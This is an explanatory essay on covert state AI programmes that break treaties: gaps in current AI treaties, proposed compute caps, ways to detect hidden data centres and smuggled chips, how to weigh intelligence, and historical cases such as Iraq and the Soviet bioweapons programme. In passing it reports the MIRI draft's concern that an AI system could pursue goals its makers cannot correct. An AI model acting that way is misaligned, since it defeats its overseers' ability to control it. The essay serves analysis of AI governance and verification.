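# Covert AI programmes that break a treaty in the name of defence

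## What treaties limit in AI today, and what a breach would be

A covert AI programme is AI work that a state runs or backs and keeps hidden, although a treaty forbids it or requires the state to declare it. The idea comes from arms control, where more than one government has accepted a limit on a class of weapons, kept building them in secret, and defended the work when others found out. The two defences that matter most here are the defensive claim, that the programme protects the country and threatens nobody, and the outdatedness claim, that technology, rivals or threats have changed so much that the reason for obeying the treaty has gone.

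As of early December 2026, no treaty in force caps how capable an AI system a state may build or how much computing power it may use on one, so breaches are still largely a future concern. There is a human-rights convention on AI, but it excludes defence. A round of talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the United States and China have made a handful of statements. Older weapons bans cover some uses of AI. Other limits have only been proposed, but two of the proposals are detailed enough to show what a breach of a real AI limit might look like.

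### Breach, withdrawal and staying outside

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies most treaty rules, covers such agreements whether they are called pacts, protocols or conventions. A state is a party once it has consented to the treaty's obligations, normally by ratifying, and the treaty has entered into force for it. Signing alone is usually not enough. A state that has signed but not yet ratified should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty is much weaker than the duty to comply with the treaty. Many treaties also set up a treaty body, which is a council, secretariat or conference that applies the text and handles suspected violations. For chemical weapons, this is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

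A breach is a party's failure to do what the treaty requires. A material breach is either a repudiation of the whole treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose, and it gives the other parties a right to respond. Suppose a treaty requires its parties to declare large data centres and bans a certain kind of AI training. Declaring a data centre a month late would be a breach, while secretly carrying out the banned training would, on almost any reading, be a material breach.

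A state breaches a treaty only when it is a party and does what the treaty forbids, or hides what the treaty obliges it to declare. Secrecy alone is not a breach. The Manhattan Project was extremely secret, but no treaty forbade it, and the same may well be true of a classified military AI project today. Withdrawing from a treaty under its own terms is not a breach either. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice, as the treaty allowed, so governments that disliked the decision could not claim a violation. A treaty also creates no duties for a state that has not agreed to them, so India did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had never joined, when it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

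Real cases can move from one of these situations to another. A party might hide forbidden work for three years, then announce its withdrawal the week after inspectors find it. Withdrawal would end its future duties, but the three years of hidden work would still be a breach. Any assessment therefore has to establish first when the state became a party, when the work began, and when, if ever, the state gave notice that it was leaving.

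### The Council of Europe convention

The first international treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention commits parties to principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy when public authorities use AI. It is looser on private companies, requiring parties to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose.

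Two exclusions take most conceivable covert state programmes outside the convention, and SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* quotes both. The first is that a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention to activities" involving AI that are "related to the protection of its national security interests". A party may still choose to apply the convention to its security services, and under the full clause, their work is still expected to respect other international law, including human rights law. The second exclusion covers military AI, because matters that relate to national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". A further clause exempts most research and development on systems not yet in use, so even a civilian project could run for a long time before the convention applied to it.

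A government accused of hiding a military AI project could therefore fully answer the accusation under this treaty by claiming that the project was for defence, even if the claim was poorly supported. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who finds the text so broad and full of caveats that it "raises serious questions" about legal certainty and enforcement. Enforcement is weak in any case, and DailyAI's *First international treaty signed to align AI with human rights* (2024) pointed out that the convention seems to carry no specific sanctions such as fines and depends mainly on monitoring.

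The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, as DailyAI reported. In mid-June 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed a ratification by the European Union, dated 15 May 2026. It showed only signatures for Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Japan and Liechtenstein. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. The database gave no date of entry into force for the EU, which suggests that the convention did not yet have enough ratifications. The database also lists every signatory in a column headed "Party", which could mislead someone looking up who has obligations. An adviser who needs the position on a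 given day can ask the Council of Europe's treaty office, which keeps the official record, though the answer would make no difference to a covert military programme.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

Governments came closer to a military limit in Geneva but did not agree on one. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons. Since 2017, a CCW expert group has worked on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which closed on 21 November, instructed the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument over 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty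 mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the end of the drafting.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a week-long dispute over whether states would agree to negotiate binding rules. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began with clear majority support. By Thursday evening its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and that night supporters of a treaty gave that up too, accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the draft still committed states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and neither was in the text by half past three.

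Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the account is sharp in tone. But its central point matches the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News. Reports differ on who was to blame. JURIST names the United States and Russia together. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which Russia did the blocking, while the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That majority could not force a decision because the CCW works by consensus, which lets any single party block one. The ICRC (2026), the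 Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, said it regretted the failure to agree a clear negotiating mandate.

A state that secretly builds an autonomous weapon today does not breach the CCW by doing so, though using the weapon may break the laws of war. The expert group has long agreed that those laws apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Russia maintained at the conference that this existing law is enough.

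The expert group's disagreements over drafting also suggest how an accused state would argue. Bruun and colleagues describe lengthy discussions during the group's ten days of meetings in 2025 over what counts as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore favoured a definition that covers only systems able to identify, select and engage a target. Most other states thought that selecting already includes identifying, and feared that adding "identify" would narrow the rules. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the qualifier "lethal", which critics saw as a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. Once in a treaty, each of these words would help determine what counts as a breach, and a government with a borderline programme would have every reason to interpret them narrowly.

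### Statements from Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any limit on advanced AI, have so far exchanged only statements. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found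 no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

None of this is a treaty. An unwritten agreement between states can bind them in principle, but someone would have to show that both leaders meant to take on a legal duty, and here the two sides' accounts differ even on what was agreed. If either country handed a military decision to a machine next year, the other could accuse it of bad faith but could not cite a clause it had broken.

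The name of a third document from the same autumn, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, can cause confusion. Signed on 29 September 2026, it provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and external audits of AI models. Mahmood (2026), in the newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, objects that the accord does not legally compel the signatories to act and does not cover autonomous weapons. No binding limit on advanced AI followed in the weeks after Geneva and Shenzhen.

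### Older treaties that AI work can break

A state can still breach a treaty with AI today by using it for something an older treaty forbids. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development of chemical weapons, whether a chemist or software proposes the molecule. A party is therefore in breach if its military laboratory uses an AI model to design a nerve agent as a weapon. The convention also forbids helping anyone else develop chemical weapons, so a government that knowingly supplied such a model to another state's weapons programme could be in breach too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has similar rules for disease agents and toxins.

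These bans depend on what something is intended for, so governments can apply them to AI without negotiating anything new. They are already in force, and nearly every state is a party. But they apply only in connection with a weapon. A general-purpose model that could help make a nerve agent, among many other things, is not a chemical weapon, and neither convention restricts how large or capable it may be. A secret project to build the world's most powerful AI system, not aimed at any particular weapon, would fall outside both treaties.

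### Two designs for a limit on advanced AI

The fullest draft of a treaty that would catch such a project comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, other states would join over time, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification.

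The draft limits training, the computation that turns data into a working model. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. The draft forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither for runs below 10^22. Existing models can stay in use. The ceiling is low by recent standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so a state that repeated either run would use about four or five times the permitted maximum. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because algorithms improve each year, so the same computation produces more capable models. Negotiators could change the thresholds before or after the agreement took effect.

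A second rule bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. An H100 running at half its peak speed in a low-precision format performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second, so 16 of them would reach the monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the ban at 10^24 in about two years. The chip limit therefore does little to keep small users below the monitoring line, but it makes a forbidden run very slow. With eight times as many chips, worth about $4 million at the same price, that run would take three months. Scher and colleagues call verification practical partly because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. That is true, but their ceiling is well below the frontier, so a breach could need far fewer.

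The draft also restricts research that advances towards ASI or would undermine verification, because better algorithms could make a cap on computation ineffective. A state might therefore breach the agreement with a few dozen people and very few chips. The inspection and sanction clauses would have to cover both banned research and violations of the computation cap.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also proposes a deal between the United States and China, but one that slows AI development instead of halting it. Auditors would check the data centres, and both countries would stay under a ceiling on capability that they raise together. Crossing that ceiling would be a breach. Outsiders can try to measure computation through the chips, electricity and time it uses, but capability can be measured only by testing the system. Since developers cannot fully predict what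 a training run will yield, a party might cross the ceiling without intending to. A treaty body would then have to determine whether the breach was accidental or deliberate, a problem that a limit on FLOP mostly avoids.

The MIRI draft argues for a halt because of misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, that developers are not on course to find out in time, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite, as evidence of concern, a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The survey measures researchers' concern rather than the risk itself. If the argument is right, it bears directly on claims of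 defence, because a system its owner cannot control protects nobody, even if it was built to defend. Plan A is designed to address concern about the pace of development. Its ceiling on capability rises in steps, which gives both governments time to examine one level before they permit the next, and because they raise it together, neither pulls ahead.

One objection to any limit is that a state would give up something valuable in exchange for a promise that its rival might secretly break. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, burden industry and markets, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They accept this because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse, though they grant that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. Mahmood adds that no two states of unequal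 strength have ever agreed to regulate a strategically critical technology in a way that removed the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. According to estimates in the column, American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and some in Washington want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate. Mahmood's historical claim covers only bilateral deals. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is openly unequal, with five recognised nuclear powers and a ban for everyone else. But that treaty let the leaders keep their weapons, whereas the MIRI draft would require the leader in AI to stop.

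## Establishing that a covert programme exists

Anyone who accuses a state of hiding a forbidden AI programme claims that a site or a stock of chips exists, that somebody is using it for the alleged work, that the state runs or backs that work, and that a treaty in force for the state forbids it. Strong evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another. For example, satellite images may prove that a building exists but reveal almost nothing about who uses it or for what.

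### The order of work

An investigator should first identify the treaty clause at issue and the date from which it bound the state. Before studying the evidence, the investigator should write down what would count as breaking that clause, because a definition written afterwards tends to fit whatever turned up. The next steps are to gather evidence from sources that do not depend on one another and then ask the accused state for an explanation. The investigator should then report a finding, how confident they are in it, and what could still change it.

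How much inspectors must prove depends on which clause they think was broken. Suppose they find 200 undeclared H100 chips in a warehouse. That alone would show a breach of the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips. To show a breach of its ban on large training runs, they would also need to know what the chips had computed. For banned research, they would need to know what the staff were working on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that a verifier can check a cap on computing power without knowing how the owner uses the chips, given a declaration and some assurance that no large undeclared clusters exist.

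The same paper describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until a good deal more research is done. These methods also work best on chips that inspectors already know about, so finding a hidden site depends mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, suggests that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years, but only after installing special checking hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust.

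Baker and colleagues note that when a state refuses to explain itself, a treaty can presume a violation or define the refusal itself as a procedural breach. The procedural rule is safer, because a state with no forbidden programme may still refuse in order to protect unrelated military secrets.

### What satellites can find

Without help from the accused state, the chance of finding a data centre depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts (MW) of electrical power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is the cooling equipment, because a facility of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the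 cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful for smaller facilities. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

The 10 MW figure comes from one open study, Joshua Clymer's 2025 work on an image classifier. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 MW, so the range between 3.2 and 10 MW is untested. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better than a public classifier. Their figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state actively conceals a facility, they do not think investigators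 can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), concludes that publicly available images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres whose location is unknown. They are most useful for checking official statements about a known site. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and in August the steel was still only nearly complete. At xAI's site in Memphis, a flight over the plant revealed 35 gas turbines, although the company had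 permits for only 15.

The importance of the 10 MW limit depends on how much compute a treaty allows in a single run. Ten thousand H100s would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. A thousand would take twelve days, and the hundred in the container just under four months. Satellites alone could not enforce a ceiling that low. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about three years. A state that wanted to finish such a run much sooner would need a much larger facility, which satellites would have a good chance of finding.

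That advantage shrinks with time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to Plan A, argues that once this trend makes academic-grade hardware enough to train a dangerous system, rivals can no longer make a deal that works without trust, because either could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

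### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for buildings. Buildings used for covert AI work are hard to identify because a cluster of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and most data centres have little to do with AI. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites. The chips come from a narrow supply chain, with fewer than 20 relevant factories, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored facility.

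Chips already in circulation are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million. That would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

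Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, though, and Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of them. Knowing the owner doesn't help much if the owner is cooperating with a covert programme. The count also leaves out consumer graphics chips, which may become more useful for training.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from forbidden use, keeping new chips inside the system, and finding hidden capacity. They argue that finding hidden capacity will fail first as violations require less computation. Inspectors can watch a known chip however small the threshold is, and a handful of companies make the new ones. But a smaller hidden site has fewer staff and less equipment, and many more innocent buildings resemble it. The argument is convincing on the technology, but the paper leaves out law, commerce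 and sovereignty. A government that refuses to admit inspectors could stop the monitoring of known chips well before any technical limit did.

Plan A's work on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power a state could hide. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before a deal. It gives an 80% interval of 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power at the start of the deal. The discussion also mentions a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. That many H100s would need about 1,500 MW, although newer chips would need less for the same computing power.

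This forecast assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. It covers the chips China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so some of them might still leave suspicious traces. The post describes substantial uncertainty and differing intuitions within the team. Astral Codex Ten similarly says that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. It also reports the team's calculation that a project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how much the project learns from research elsewhere, which is much harder to measure than the number of chips.

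### What chip smuggling shows

The best evidence of chips disappearing in practice comes from smuggling into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 (a 90% interval). The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

The estimate combines two calculations. For the first, Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and journalism, and reached a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Two allegations, neither of which had been through a trial, make up almost nine-tenths of the raw total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees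 of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, journalists reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at the company's sites.

For the second calculation, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first.

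The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI allows for 10 to 80%. Before any discounts, 282,000 alleged chips would imply a total of about 350,000 if the share is 80%, and 2.8 million if it is 10%. The estimate also excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Smuggling on this scale is a reason to doubt that 1.4% is a safe upper bound on what a state could hide, though the two figures measure different things. Epoch AI counts chips that crossed a border over two years under export controls with many gaps, while Plan A assumes much tighter controls and a single year of diversion. The smuggling broke American export law rather than a treaty, and Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips. Epoch AI's estimate also does not identify who uses the chips, so it cannot establish that the Chinese state has a covert programme.

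### Research that needs few chips

Some forbidden work would leave almost no physical trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced around half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A cluster that small is also well within the MIRI draft's chip limit, so the research itself would be the only breach.

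Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only in large training runs. A covert team that wanted to advance the state of the art would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find. It would also need researchers with rare skills. Scher estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for an international body to keep in touch with. But AI systems already do part of this research and may soon do most of it, and they are easier to copy and harder to notice than people.

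Scher catalogues 28 verification mechanisms, and those aimed at covert projects rely mainly on people. Whistleblowers come first in an informal ranking of these methods. An American programme for reporting financial misconduct pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Investigators could also interview researchers and search premises under international warrants for the notes and records that research usually leaves. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers precedents for both interviews and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site), although no party has ever requested a challenge inspection. Scher also includes lie detectors but notes that scientists have not established their reliability. Nobody has tried these methods against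 a secret AI project.

### How much a signal should change belief

Most of these methods produce signals rather than proof. An invented example shows how to weigh them. Suppose past experience suggests a 5% chance that a state has a covert programme. An intelligence agency then reports unusual purchases of cooling equipment, a signal that appears in 60% of cases where a state has such a programme and 5% of cases where it doesn't.

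Of 1,000 such states, 50 would be guilty, and 30 of those would show the signal. About 47 of the 950 innocent states would show it too. Only 30 of the roughly 77 states with the signal, or about 39%, would therefore be guilty. Although the signal is twelve times as common among guilty states as among innocent ones, most states that show it are innocent because innocent states are so much more numerous.

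A second signal with the same error rates, from an independent source, would appear in 18 of the 30 guilty states and two or three of the 47 innocent ones. For a state that shows both signals, the probability of guilt rises to about 88%.

That jump requires the two reports to be independent. If both go back to the same informant, the probability stays at 39%. Partial overlap is more common. Suppose the two agencies bought the same trade data, so that once the first signal has appeared, the second follows in 80% of guilty cases and 50% of innocent ones. The probability then rises only to about 50%, but an analyst who overlooked the shared data would report 88%.

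The smuggling estimates rely partly on the same evidence and figures. Several cases appear in both of Epoch AI's calculations, and press reports of sales inside China may describe some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI's model of the grey market follows an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The newsletter ChinaTalk, which estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, also started from the Center's figures. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

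The starting probability matters just as much. The first signal in the example raises a prior of 1% to 11%, and a prior of 20% to 75%. Two governments can disagree about the same evidence only because their priors differ, so each should state its prior.

A search that finds nothing is evidence against a covert programme only if it could have found one. If the cooling signal does not appear, the probability of a programme falls from 5% to about 2%. At a small site, where a covert programme would produce the signal only 10% of the time, its absence lowers the probability only to 4.7%.

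### Two false alarms

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned the next month and had found no stockpiles by March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded. The team that searched the country afterwards found only old munitions. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

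Much of the apparent corroboration for Iraq's weapons programmes was not independent. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let American officers question. An American agency had already labelled one of the supporting sources a fabricator. The CIA also thought that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, but the Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought, correctly, that the tubes were better suited to rockets.

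Iraq's conduct made it easier for analysts to conclude wrongly that it still had banned weapons. It had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, which gave analysts good reason to think it was likely to be hiding weapons again. Obstruction looked like a strong sign of guilt, but Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors even without the weapons, because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to remain unsure what weapons Iraq had.

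The suspicion about Kumchang-ri, in North Korea, ended differently. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Send Top-Level Delegation to N. Korea*, satellite photographs and other intelligence suggested in the summer of 1998 that a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri might be meant to hide a plutonium plant. North Korea replied that the site served national security and was not nuclear, according to the Arms Control Association. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, gave a plausible innocent explanation in *North Korea's Underground Construction*: the country put many kinds of facility underground. Quinones urged the United States to demand an inspection before it reached a conclusion.

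The United States refused a North Korean demand for $300 million but agreed in March 1999 to increase food aid sharply, the Los Angeles Times reported. Fourteen American specialists visited the site in May and found "an extensive, empty tunnel complex", according to a State Department spokesman quoted by the Arms Control Association. The official report in June, which Disarmament Diplomacy published as *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor in its existing size and layout, according to FAS's summary. A second team found the tunnels unchanged and still empty a year later, according to the State Department's *Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

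These visits disproved a claim about one site, but they could not show that North Korea had no covert programme anywhere. It was working on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. An inspection report should therefore state which place, period and activity its findings cover.

### How much proof each response needs

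A treaty body has to decide what to do while it is still uncertain whether a state is guilty. It can set the confidence it requires by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let *c* be the harm of acting against an innocent state and *b* the harm avoided by acting against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of guilt is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful accusation would do nine times as much harm as a rightful one prevents, the threshold is 90%. Even a 5% suspicion can justify a polite question, because asking does so little harm.

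Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings from mildest to most severe: requests for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. They do not say what standard of proof each one requires. The standards below are suggestions based on the comparison of harms, and no treaty uses them.

| Response | Suggested confidence | Evidence needed |
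|---|---|---|
| Private request for clarification | 5% or less | One credible anomaly, such as chips missing from a declaration |
| Focused investigation or challenge inspection | About 20 to 40% | A specific site or organisation, and a signal that is much rarer among innocent states |
| Temporary shutdown of named facilities | Above 50%, or less if severe harm is imminent | Two sources with no common origin, and a date for review |
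| Formal finding of material breach, with sanctions | Above 90% | Physical and human evidence that agree, proof of the state's role, and a reply from the accused |
| Use of force | Near certainty | All of the above, direct evidence of the forbidden activity, and a separate legal basis |

In the invented example, a single signal would justify an inspection but not a sanction, since 61% of the states that show it are innocent. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter states from committing many small, ambiguous violations, but a treaty body that imposed them on the basis of this signal alone would punish innocent states more often than guilty ones. Refusal of an inspection that the treaty requires is easier to penalise, because the body doesn't first have to decide what the site contains.

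International courts require stronger proof for graver charges. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity. But in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, it had accepted that a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible to obtain, and so allowed more use of circumstantial evidence, as long as the facts left no room for reasonable doubt. A covert AI programme on a state's own soil would be similarly hard to prove directly.

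Someone who thinks a forbidden AI system could kill everyone may object that *b* is so large that almost any suspicion justifies almost any response. The objection has force for inspections and short shutdowns, because the treaty body can reverse them if it proves wrong. But a military attack on a nuclear-armed state could also cause a catastrophe, so *c* is enormous too. Besides the intelligence about the programme, the case for attacking would depend on estimates of both harms that nobody can check beforehand.

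## How governments justify a forbidden programme as defensive

When other states expose a forbidden programme, the government behind it usually defends the work with one or more of five arguments. Each depends on premises that a treaty body can check separately.

| Justification | What the government claims | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted activity | The treaty allows this kind of work | The treaty contains such an exception, and the scale, equipment and purpose of the work fit it |
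| Rival cheating | The other side is already breaking the treaty | The rival has a forbidden programme, and a secret breach protects the country better than exposing the rival would |
| Threat study | Defenders must build the threat to learn how to stop it | They could not learn enough any other way, and they build no more than the study needs |
| Hedge | The treaty may collapse, and the country must be ready | Collapse is a real prospect, and lawful preparation would be too slow |
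| Counter-accusation | The accuser is the real violator | The accuser did break the treaty, and that breach excuses this one |

A government can deny a breach by claiming that its work is permitted or that it is only studying a threat. If it argues that a rival is cheating or that it needs a hedge, it comes close to admitting a breach, so it has good reason to use those arguments only with its own officials and scientists. Its internal justification can therefore differ a great deal from what it tells other states.

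### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention lets parties keep disease agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, because nobody can develop a vaccine without them. The British draft would have banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site checks. Soviet and American negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union signed in April 1972, and the convention entered into force in March 1975.

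At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme breached the convention from 1975, when the treaty took effect. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight standby plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order, far more than any protective purpose would need.

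In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main research institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but talks on opening Russia's military laboratories failed in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia's official position is again that the Soviet Union did only the defensive research that the convention allows, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

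Scientists inside the programme heard a different justification. Zilinskas and Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the programme, interviewed former staff of its secret laboratories. All of them had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but others may well have believed it. The United States had renounced its programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in front of journalists. But the Soviet health minister, who toured a former American weapons site in 1972, complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet side suspected that the work had moved to universities and companies.

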